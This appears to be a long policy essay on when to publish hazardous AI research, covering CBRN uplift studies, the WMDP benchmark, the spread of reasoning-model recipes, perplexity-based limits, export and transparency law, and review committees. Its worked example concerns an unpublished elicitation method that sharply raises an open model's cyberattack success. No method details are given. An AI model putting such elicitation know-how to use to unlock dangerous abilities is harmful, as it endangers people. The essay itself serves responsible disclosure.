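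A study by Amazon researchers and outside specialists shows how much of a report can be harmless. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked people with little training to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with an AI model and some with only internet search. The researchers explained who could take part, how experts scored the plans and what would count as a material improvement, and they described in general terms the stages a plan had to cover. With these definitions, readers can interpret the main result, that the model made a confirmed material difference only in the radiological domain, without seeing anybody's plan. The definitions also help readers avoid concluding that the model never gave expert-level instructions in the other domains, because by another measure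 it sometimes did.

Many reports leave out even this much. Gupta and colleagues cite a review that found that no developer's model report met a standard set of criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. Fear of helping attackers can't fully explain these gaps, since a definition of who took part is useless to an attacker.

Evaluators can write proxy questions for the task set. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which Nathaniel Li and colleagues published in March 2024, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The team started from a threat model for each field, and specialists then wrote questions about knowledge that is close to hazardous knowledge or a precursor to it. Other specialists checked the questions for sensitive material, and the team removed anything that might break export rules. A model that does badly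 on these questions probably doesn't know the dangerous material either. Because the questions are public, any laboratory can run the same test.

A high WMDP score is harder to interpret, because a model may know the nearby material and still be unable to help with a weapon. The questions also have flaws that outsiders could find only because the questions were public. For example, a model could often get the biology questions used in the Deep Ignorance experiments right by choosing the longest answer. Developers can also train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. It therefore makes sense for an evaluator to publish a proxy set and keep a smaller, more realistic set private, with a custodian who can run it for others.

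*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes four levels of disclosure for evaluators who work inside a developer's offices with access much like an employee's. The levels are no publication, a bare statement that the review took place, a summary of the findings, and a detailed report with methods and evidence. The first two protect secrets well but give outsiders no way to judge the developer, and a bare statement may mislead people into thinking the developer passed. A summary gives policymakers most of what they need, while a detailed report also lets other experts check the reasoning.

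Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but not findings that merely embarrass it, and the evaluators would state whether the redactions affect their conclusions. In practice, developers have had more freedom to redact. When the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, OpenAI could redact any non-public information outside an agreed description of the work.

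These proposals concern a developer's internal systems and fit elicitation methods imperfectly. They give the right to redact to the developer, which will want to protect its own secrets. But a strong elicitation method may be most dangerous when someone applies it to another company's downloadable model, and the developer has no particular reason to redact the method because of that danger. The evaluators should therefore check for this hazard themselves and publish a detailed report that omits the method but states how strong it is.

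### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

The training recipe behind OpenAI's o1 model, announced on 12 September 2024, is a clear recent example of one that began as a secret and came into general use. OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering by using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4o. OpenAI published charts showing that the results improved with more of this training and with more time to think, but it kept the algorithm, the data and the details of the rewards secret. It also hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

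The Chinese company DeepSeek showed a preview of a similar model on 20 November. On 20 January 2025, just over four months after OpenAI's announcement, it released DeepSeek-R1 with downloadable weights and a paper explaining the algorithm, the rewards and the order of the training stages. By DeepSeek's own measurements, R1 scored 79.8 percent on the same competition and the version of o1 then available scored 79.2 percent. DeepSeek later said this training cost $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the model it started from. It did not release the training data or code.

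Other laboratories built reasoning models without DeepSeek's paper. Alibaba released one called QwQ in November 2024, and Google released one in December. Moonshot, another Chinese company, announced Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1, with its own account of the method and a score of 77.5 percent. These teams knew from OpenAI's work that such a model was possible. They also had OpenAI's hints about reinforcement learning and much earlier published research, including the main algorithm behind R1, which DeepSeek had described in February 2024. That was enough for a strong laboratory to produce a reasoning model within two to four months of OpenAI's announcement in September. Some of the teams may have started before then, so the announcement may not explain all of their progress.

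Smaller groups followed within weeks. Sky-T1 and TinyZero came from Berkeley, DeepScaleR from another Berkeley-led group, s1 from a team led by Stanford researchers, and DAPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. The costs below exclude the cost of developing the open models each group started from.

| Date in 2025 | Project | What the group did | Reported cost | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
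| 10 January | Sky-T1 | Trained an open model on QwQ's answers | Under $450 | 43% |
| 24 January | TinyZero | Used reinforcement learning on a small model | Under $30 | None (it learned a number game) |
| 31 January | s1 | Trained an open model on 1,000 answers from a Google model | Under $50 | 57% |
| 10 February | DeepScaleR | Gave a small version of R1 more reinforcement learning | About $4,500 | 43%, up from 29% |
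| March | DAPO | Used reinforcement learning on an open model | Not reported | 50% |

DeepSeek's published method can't account for all five, because Sky-T1 came out ten days before it. Sky-T1 and s1 were trained to copy the answers of an existing reasoning model, which requires access to such a model but not its recipe. DeepScaleR depended heavily on the weights DeepSeek had released. TinyZero and DAPO are the best evidence of what the method itself added, because they used reinforcement learning on ordinary open models.

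DAPO also shows that DeepSeek's paper left out details needed to reproduce its results. When the DAPO team first implemented the published algorithm, their model scored 30 percent, although DeepSeek had reported 47 percent from the same starting model. The team worked out the missing details themselves, then published their improvements with the code and data. The omissions therefore delayed a competent team by about two months at most.

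The existence proof mainly helped laboratories that could already train large models, while the method extended reinforcement learning to groups with much less money. The answers and weights let others copy the ability cheaply. These effects can't be separated completely, because DeepSeek released its method and weights on the same day. But a laboratory that keeps its recipe secret while selling detailed answers from the finished model shouldn't expect secrecy to stop others from reproducing the ability for long.

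### The case for open recipes

People who favour open publication can point to some benefits in this case. In March 2025 Zichen Liu and colleagues showed that the algorithm DeepSeek had published contained a bias that tended to make wrong answers longer, and corrected it. Nobody outside OpenAI could have done the same for o1. DeepSeek also submitted its work to *Nature*, whose reviewers obtained more detail about the training data and safety tests before the journal published it in September 2025.

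Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Puro-2B*, make a broader argument for researchers with small budgets. They distinguish open-weight models from open-recipe models, whose data, code and settings are also public; R1 falls between the two. With a complete recipe, academics can change one part of the training and see the effect, which they can't do with finished weights alone. The team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on consumer graphics cards for about $6,900 in computing. They estimate that reproducing SmolLM3-3B, a somewhat larger open-recipe model, would cost $719,000.

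A model of that size is no threat, and their experiment is a good example of research that secrecy would prevent. But they reduced the cost partly by improving the recipe, and others can use some of those improvements to train larger models. A general recipe has broad benefits and poses only an indirect hazard, which favours publication in most cases. The case for delay is stronger when a recipe produces a specific dangerous ability, or a level of general ability that no downloadable model yet has.

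### Disclosing a measurement to agree limits

Developers might also have a safety reason to reveal something about their training. To agree on a limit on how strong a model anyone trains, they need to know how strong each other's models are. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for this in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed tracking how well a model predicts text before the later training that turns it into a product.

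A language model gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its log-perplexity is

−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

OpenAI measured how well its models predicted text from its internal codebase that it had kept out of training, with lower scores meaning better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began producing mathematics that Pachocki considers groundbreaking. If the scores use natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose from 37 percent at 0.99 to 47 percent at 0.76.

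Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know which ones. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to pass it until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he set no first limit or date.

The essay reveals the trend and its steep acceleration in 2026, which OpenAI attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in computing. It also reveals that AI systems helped design the latest models. It gives no architecture, training data mixture or algorithm. A competitor learns that 0.76 is achievable and that reaching it may be very rewarding, but not how to do it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* points out that developers normally guard such figures as trade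 secrets, and OpenAI acknowledges that publishing them helps its rivals.

Comparing companies' results is difficult because they divide text into different tokens and train on different data. Microsoft soon reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, but it could compare this directly with OpenAI's result only because it uses the same tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggesting a measure that doesn't depend on the tokens. Developers would still need common test data that none of them had trained on. An outside custodian could hold it, and embedded evaluators could run the test on each company's models.

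The measure also misses the kind of progress that o1 represented. Pachocki concedes that learning to reason greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. thezvi notes that on OpenAI's own chart, GPT-5.2 is little better than GPT-4 from almost three years earlier. A limit on perplexity alone would have restrained almost none of the progress in between. It also would not account for any elicitation method published afterwards. Developers would need a second limit, based on tests of dangerous abilities with strong elicitation.

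Even so, OpenAI was right to publish. The figures give policymakers and other developers information they can't get from released products, and contain almost nothing an attacker could use. This information is especially valuable because Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to more than two dozen sources in Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The same argument wouldn't justify publishing the training recipe, since developers can agree on a limit without knowing how to reach it.

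### A worked decision

Suppose a small non-profit tests AI models on 60 simulated attacks on computer networks. With an ordinary harness, the best downloadable model completes 12. One researcher then adds new tooling and a few hours of further training, at a total cost of $2,000, and the model completes 27. Until then, only closed models with strict safeguards had done so well.

The result matches the trigger list because the method brings out a dangerous ability in a model that anyone can download. The researcher tells two colleagues and keeps the code off the shared drive. They write new test tasks in case the model had seen the old ones in training. They also try the method on two more downloadable models. One improves by 18 percentage points and the other by 4, so the method clearly works on some downloadable models but not all.

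The group next considers who would gain from publication. The largest AI companies probably have something similar already. Most criminals could use the code, and fewer could rebuild the method from a good description. Among defenders, software maintainers could find flaws in their own programs, and other evaluators would stop underestimating the models they test. The developers of downloadable models need the information most urgently, because one of them might release a new model next month based on a score that is far too low.

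The group guesses that someone else would find the method in six months on average. Defenders would need nine months to fix the most serious flaws without the method, five if it were public, and six if only selected partners had it. Sharing it with partners would also risk a leak, which would take twelve months on average. Under the simple model of delay described earlier, telling nobody leaves 4.3 months of exposure, publishing leaves 5, and telling the partners leaves 2.9. If the other figures stayed the same, publishing would leave less exposure than telling the partners only if someone else was likely to find the method within about a month.

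The group therefore chooses managed access. It gives the method to government testing institutes and a few experienced evaluators, who agree to conditions on its use. Software maintainers can submit their programs and receive reports of the flaws. Developers can submit unreleased models and receive the scores but not the code, so they learn about the danger before they release the weights. If a developer won't hand over a model, an approved evaluator can run the test on the developer's premises.

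Once the partners have started work, the group publishes the threat model, the range of scores, the cost of the tests and a warning that ordinary harnesses had underestimated some downloadable models by up to 25 percentage points. It withholds the names of those models, the method and the transcripts. Attackers will still learn from this that a stronger elicitation method exists, but developers and policymakers need the warning to set their safety buffers. The group will review the restriction every three months and lift it when an equivalent method is public or the partners have fixed an agreed share of the severe flaws.

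This decision depends on whether the method works on models that people can download. If the new tasks had shown that the first result was a mistake and the method improved only one company's hosted model, the group would have notified that company privately, given it 90 days to block the method, and then published everything.

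## Settling who decides and under what rules

The non-profit in the last example made its decision alone. Suppose four other groups have found the same elicitation method, and the five have made no agreement about publishing it. Each wants to publish only if that would do more good than harm. If four withhold the method and the most optimistic group posts it, everyone has it, so that group has in effect decided for all five.

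Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. They assume that publication has a true value V, which is negative if it would do net harm, and that each group's estimate of V is off by a random error. A group publishes when its estimate comes out above zero. If F(x) is the probability that the error is below x, the chance that a particular group wrongly publishes a harmful finding is

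p = 1 − F(−V)

and the chance that at least one of N groups does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose publication would do one unit of harm, so that V is −1, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one. A group then publishes only if it overestimates V by more than one unit, which has a 16 percent chance of happening. The chance that at least one of the five groups publishes is 58 percent, and with ten groups it rises to 82 percent.

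The problem in this model comes entirely from the number of groups that can act alone, since nobody in it is selfish or biased towards publishing. Real researchers also want credit and grants, which probably makes the problem worse.

### Ways to lift the curse

The simplest remedy is for the groups to talk to each other, since one may have missed something. But talking can spread the hazardous information, and a group may not know who else has the finding. And people often disagree even after seeing the same evidence.

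A group that can't talk to the others can still take their likely judgments into account. The highest bidder at an auction has probably overestimated the lot's value, so a careful bidder offers less than her own estimate. Similarly, a group that is inclined to publish should ask what it would think if every other group had examined the finding and decided not to publish. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the threshold for publishing if the true values of possible disclosures are also spread around zero with a standard deviation of one. With two groups, each should publish only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. At a threshold of 1, the chance that one of four groups publishes the harmful finding falls from 50 percent to 9 percent, while a finding that would do one unit of good is still published 94 percent of the time.

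The groups can also keep their own opinions but hand over the decision, for example to a vote or to an authority such as a law or a journal's screening rules. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias towards publishing, but nobody would accept that one. In 1974 American microbiologists stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different sources) until a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines the next year.

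The table applies the assumptions of the first example to five groups under different rules.

| Rule | Chance of publishing a finding that does one unit of harm | Chance of publishing a finding that does one unit of good |
|---|---|---|
| Any group may publish | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| One chosen group decides | 16% | 84% |
| A majority decides | 3% | 97% |
| The groups act on the average of their estimates | 1% | 99% |
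| Four of the five must agree | 0.3% | 82% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

If all five groups must agree to publish, any one of them can suppress a useful result, and at least one does so 58 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse and compare it with vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. A finding suppressed by mistake can still come out later, so it makes sense to accept more errors of that kind. For a serious hazard, requiring four votes out of five looks like a reasonable compromise.

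### Objections to deferring

These figures assume that the groups make independent mistakes. If half the variance of each group's error comes from something they all share, such as the same flawed risk assessment, the chance that at least one of the five publishes falls from 58 to about 41 percent. If they share the whole error, it falls to 16 percent, but voting can't lower it further because all five groups hold the same opinion. Laboratories that all ask the same AI model how dangerous a finding is may come close to sharing the whole error without noticing.

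Whistleblowers pose a harder problem. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought he shouldn't, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may be more likely to remember unilateral acts that turned out well than those that didn't. They also suggest that the vote could include people who weren't able to act themselves. And the curse could be real even if excessive deference to authority more than cancelled it out in earlier centuries.

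Widening the vote is the best of these replies, but Ellsberg's case also differs from the release of a hazardous method. The public needed the papers themselves to judge the government's conduct. Someone can usually expose a laboratory's dangerous research without giving the details that would let others repeat it, so a rule that bars only the release of methods need not silence them.

Deciding who should vote is also hard. If only the groups that have a method can vote, the result will favour publication, because groups that thought the work too dangerous never developed it. Bostrom and colleagues also doubt that a participant who intends to ignore an unfavourable result should have a vote. Deferring to national law has a similar bias towards publication, since the country most in favour of publishing can then decide for the rest.

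### Who is in a position to decide

In practice an author deals with an employer, a funder and perhaps a journal, each of which knows different things. She rarely assembles five independent groups. The table compares the power that the employer, funder and journal had over the two H5N1 papers with the power they have over a paper from an AI company that pays for its own research.

| Decider | What it knows | What may distort its judgement | Power over the virus papers | Power over an AI company's paper |
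|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | The method in detail, but often little about misuse | Credit and career | Could withhold details or announce the result | Much the same, and can post working code if the company allows it |
| Employer | The project and its commercial value | Reputation and competitive position | Could have asked for a delay | Strong, through contracts and control of the code |
| Funder | The proposal and progress reports | A wish to see results from its money | Could set conditions, and NIH also managed the advisory board | None, because the company is the funder |
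| Journal or conference | Technical reviews, with little security advice | A wish to publish important work | Could refuse or redact the papers | Can refuse the paper, but the company can post it anyway |
| Preprint server | The manuscript | Speed and volume | Very little, because few virologists used one | Can decline the paper, but other sites may take it |
| Government | Intelligence about possible attackers | Diplomacy, and its own interest in the method | Advice, funding and a Dutch export licence | Advice and pressure, and licences for some private transfers |

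No single person or institution has both the knowledge and the neutrality to decide whether hazardous research should be published. The author understands the method best but also has the most to gain from publishing it. Officials may know who would use the method, but they may also want it for themselves. Journals are more independent, but Imperiale and Casadevall, two former members of the US biosecurity board, say journals are often poorly equipped for the decision and left to make it alone. In 2018 the two were still calling for a national board that editors could consult.

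These weaknesses mattered less for the virus papers because the controls worked together. NIH had paid for the experiments, two journals held the manuscripts for months, and the scientists wanted to publish in those journals badly enough to wait. An AI company can approve a paper and post it with the code the same day. Imperiale and Casadevall point out that by 2018, preprint servers and journals that publish almost anything for a fee had begun to weaken the controls in biology too.

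Funding terms, conference rules and competition can all push towards publication or release. The Partnership on AI describes a team that discovers a hazard halfway through a project whose funding requires it to publish everything, and another whose paper a conference rejects because the team withheld its training data. It also imagines a company that delays a system to work on safeguards, and a competitor that then launches a similar system without them. Funders and conferences could easily solve the first two problems by adding an exception for hazardous material to their terms, but the third requires an agreement between competitors.

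An AI company owns the code and the computers and can forbid its staff to publish, which a university usually cannot do. It may also have commercial reasons to forbid publication, particularly of a training recipe, so large companies probably suppress recipes wrongly more often than they publish them wrongly. For elicitation methods, the unilateralist's curse would predict the opposite mistake, because many small groups can develop one on a public model and gain a reputation by releasing it.

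### American law on publishing research

In September 1985 President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. American officials feared that the Soviet bloc was collecting research for military use, but a National Academy of Sciences study had found that universities and open scientific communication contributed little to the problem. The directive therefore aims to keep the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the government must classify the work, and each agency must consider whether to do so before it awards a grant. Imperiale and Casadevall explain that it was too late for classification to be practical for the H5N1 papers because the researchers had already done the work in an unclassified setting.

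The directive covers only federally funded research, and its definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary work, whose results companies ordinarily keep to themselves. When an AI company funds its own research, officials therefore have no grant to review, and the company can't rely on the government's promise not to restrict the results. Even for university research, the directive allows restrictions under other American statutes. An early commentary, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, found a loophole for government control in the directive and the memorandum that accompanied it.

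The government can use export law to restrict unclassified research. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires licences to send certain technology and software abroad, or to share them with some foreigners. But BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, as in force in August 2026, exempts unclassified material that is available to the public without restriction. Posting it on an open website is enough. The exemption also covers a manuscript sent to editors and reviewers, as long as the author intends it to become public if accepted. The exceptions are narrow and concern some encryption software and files that a machine can use to make a gun.

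The exemption gives researchers an incentive to publish a hazardous method rather than share it privately. The results of fundamental research stay outside the rules while the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so. Once they decide to keep some of the technology or software restricted, that part becomes subject to the rules. A laboratory can therefore generally publish a hazardous method openly without a licence, but if it gives the same method privately to three vetted evaluators abroad, it has to check whether it needs one. Often it doesn't, depending on the technology, the destination and the user, but checking still adds legal fees and delay to the more careful choice.

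Researchers can partly avoid this by voluntarily submitting work to the US government for review before publication. BIS still treats such work as intended for publication if the researchers release it in line with the review. A specific exemption for sharing hazardous findings with approved defenders would be better, because the rules would then no longer favour publishing to everyone.

The U.S. Constitution also limits what a stricter law could do. Courts are very reluctant to allow a prior restraint, which is an order forbidding publication. In the Pentagon Papers case, the Supreme Court let newspapers continue printing the documents Ellsberg had leaked because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a restraint.

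A dangerous method might be a harder case. In 1979 the staff of the *Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works, when only four governments were thought to know. The staff accepted that publishing this might help other countries build one, but believed that undermining nuclear secrecy justified the risk. Bostrom and colleagues use the staff's decision to publish as an example of unilateral action. A federal judge blocked the article for about six months. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful.

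The constitutional protection applies only against the government. A company can enforce a confidentiality agreement against an employee who wants to publish, and a funder can attach conditions to a grant. The Supreme Court also has not settled whether a file of model weights counts as speech.

### European law and the position of AI models

The European Union replaced its 2009 export regulation in 2021 but kept both exemptions Fouchier had claimed. An elicitation method that makes a model better at breaking into computers would probably not count as basic research, because it has a specific practical aim. The Dutch government's 2012 position on manuscripts sent to foreign journals was also stricter than the American rule.

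The exemptions matter only if the technology is on the control list or officials invoke one of the regulation's wider powers, such as those over weapons of mass destruction. The European list covers many biological agents and some tools for breaking into computers, but it has no general entry for AI model weights or training recipes.

The United States briefly had such an entry. In January 2025 BIS issued a rule that required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), the rule exempted published weights and closed models that took less computing to train than the most powerful published one. It did not necessarily cover a model's architecture or supporting code, and BIS thought no existing model had reached the threshold.

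BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, but the rule still had legal force a year later, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS rescinded the rule, including its control on weights, effective 19 November 2026. The replacement focuses on advanced chips and on foreign companies that rent computing power from data centres, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). At the end of 2026, therefore, the United States has no specific export control on the weights of advanced models, and a developer who posts weights openly can rely on the general exemption for published material.

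The American government can still act without a specific rule. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get export licences before offering its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person. A second letter two weeks later exempted certain trusted partners, according to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*. Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, while access to Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions.

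The department never published either letter, so outsiders couldn't check its reasons. The letters also worked only because Anthropic hosts the models and could cut off access to them. To stop a hazardous release, officials have to act before it happens, but they often learn about an AI paper only when it is published.

### Redaction in AI transparency laws

New laws require AI developers to publish safety information but let them redact hazardous details. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and to report on each new model when they release it. They may make redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five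 years. Officials don't automatically receive the full text, though the developers do send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

New York's legislature at first went further. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division ask to see a developer's safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law. A developer preparing for January 2027, when the act takes effect, should therefore go by the amended text, which may not give officials that right.

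The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives officials the most access. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office their safety frameworks and model reports, redacted only where national security law requires. They publish summaries where these are needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and may leave out sensitive commercial information and details whose release would undermine their safeguards.

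For hazardous detail, the European arrangement is the best of the three because someone outside the company can compare the full text with the public version. California's requirement to justify redactions is useful, but a reader who sees only the justification cannot test it. None of these rules was written for research papers, so a university group that publishes a new elicitation method for somebody else's model has no duty under them to report it or submit it for review.

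### When "hazard" hides something else

California and the European code both let a developer remove trade secrets and dangerous details from the same document, which makes it easy to pass off one as the other. The Partnership on AI warned of companies that adopt restrictive release policies to protect intellectual property but claim to do so out of responsibility.

Commercial secrecy can also hide embarrassing results. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers found it harder to publish results that made Google's models look worse than competitors'. The accounts came mostly from unnamed current and former staff, so they are weak evidence about any particular paper. The reported motive was competition, but a company with that motive could describe the same embargo as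 a safety measure.

Charities and funders can have the same problem. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that fear of information hazards has made newcomers to biosecurity defer to senior people whose reasons they can't examine. It also describes advocates who ask governments to adopt policies but can't explain the threat behind them. The post relies on personal experience and anonymous comments. A reply from the head of a biosecurity grants programme is stronger evidence, because she had an interest in defending the secrecy. She admitted that her organisation could share much more, and that its reasons for not doing so included the time it would take, relations with donors and public image.

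Several questions help distinguish a real hazard from an excuse. Would the company still want the detail kept secret if a competitor had discovered it? Has it withheld only what an attacker would need, or also scores that make its product look bad? Has it shown the full version to anyone free to disagree? A company that withholds a method but publishes the unflattering scores is more credible than one that withholds both.

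Commercial secrecy is often legitimate, and developers should label it as commercial. If developers marked each redaction "commercial" or "hazard", an outside reviewer could concentrate on the hazard claims. A passage redacted for both reasons should carry both marks, since the commercial reason may remain after the hazard has gone.

### A committee with a deadline

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a procedure for deciding when researchers may withhold something as hazardous. Each restriction goes to a review committee that includes at least the principal investigator, a safety reviewer unconnected with the study and an outside subject expert. A company may replace the outside expert with its own safety team if the knowledge is proprietary, but it still needs a named external reviewer for any claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk.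 A standing body has to decide on restrictions, and keep minutes, for claims that will justify deploying a model or making policy.

The committee signs a record with five parts:

- Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale.
- How plausible the harm is and how large it would be.
- Whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce it.
- Which of four levels of disclosure applies, from fully public to delayed release.
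- A date or condition for considering the restriction again.

If any part is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log shows the level of disclosure, the kinds of material withheld, the date for reconsideration and the committee members' names. Anyone can challenge the restriction, the committee's independence or a failure to lift the restriction on time. A new committee then reviews the case, and at least half its members must have taken no part in the original decision.

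This is a good defence against the abuses described above, because a company that wants to hide an embarrassing result would have to find an outsider willing to sign a false account of the danger. The deadline matters too, because restrictions otherwise tend to last until somebody remembers them. In the botulinum case, outsiders couldn't establish who had asked for the secrecy, which a log of this kind would have recorded.

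However, the procedure only guards against wrongly withholding something, because researchers need the committee's approval to withhold but can publish without consulting anyone. An author who is optimistic about the risks therefore never has to consult the committee, although she is the person most likely to cause the unilateralist's curse. If a finding matches a trigger list, full publication should also require the committee's approval. The finding should stay private until the committee decides, even if this leaves the record incomplete.

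The record needs two more entries, one on how withholding the material would hurt defenders and one on how soon someone else is likely to find it. Its five parts describe only the danger of releasing the material, so a committee could complete the form perfectly and still restrict a method that would be public within a month anyway.

The public log is also a risk. An entry that names a model and a type of attack may show a skilled reader where to look, though "prompts withheld" reveals little. For the most serious findings, it would be safer to give the entry to an independent custodian and publish it later. Appeals also expose the material to more people, at least two more if a three-person committee's decision goes to a new committee of the same size.

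Navaie also uses the same four disclosure levels for information hazards and commercial confidentiality, so a reader may not be able to tell from the level alone which concern applies. The principal investigator, who has an obvious interest in the decision, holds one of the seats, and there may be as few as three. The investigator should present the case and answer questions but leave the decision to the others.

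Nobody has shown that the procedure works. Navaie tested a different part of the proposal, a scoring system for research papers, by applying it to eight well-known alignment papers. Two people scored three of them and agreed on 83 percent of the individual scores. This suggests that people can use the scoring system consistently, but the test didn't examine whether a committee would make good decisions about hazards. Navaie calls the whole code a well-specified proposal, not a validated intervention.

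Getting laboratories to adopt the procedure is also difficult, because one that accepts the extra work may fall behind competitors that don't. Navaie suggests that conferences require the procedure for important safety claims, that funders pay for independent checks, and that governments favour suppliers who follow it. Conference requirements would influence academics more than companies, which can do without conferences. Large customers, including governments, may have more influence over companies.

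### What laboratories have written down

Several AI organisations have stated publicly what they release by default, and their policies differ widely. OpenAI said in its 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing, but also to make sharing research on safety, policy and standards more important. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, announced the same year that it would keep its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally doesn't publish research on improving AI capabilities, because it doesn't want to speed up progress in that area.

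These statements show an organisation's general attitude but give little idea of how it would handle a particular paper. They don't name a person who decides, set a deadline or offer outsiders a way to object. Conjecture, a London company that Connor Leahy co-founded after deciding not to release his copy of GPT-2, published a more practical policy in 2022. It sorts information into secret, private and public, with rules about who may share it with whom. This helps staff avoid accidental leaks. But the policy is internal, and outsiders couldn't tell if the company had wrongly kept something secret.

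Secrecy by default suits a small group that works on hazardous methods and has no product to sell. It is riskier at a large company, which already has commercial reasons to withhold findings. A better policy for a large company is to publish evaluation results and safety research by default, and to require a signed reason and an expiry date for each exception.

The non-profit with the elicitation method could put most of this into a one-page policy. Any member of staff could stop a release for two weeks by writing down a specific concern. Five people, at least three of them from outside the group, would then read the finding and write down their estimates before discussing them, so that the first confident speaker doesn't sway the rest. Full publication would need four votes. Without them, the group would restrict only the parts the readers had identified as dangerous, and the vote would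 lapse after three months unless the readers renewed it. When the three months ended, the method would stay private until the readers had met, but the director would have to explain any delay to somebody outside the organisation.
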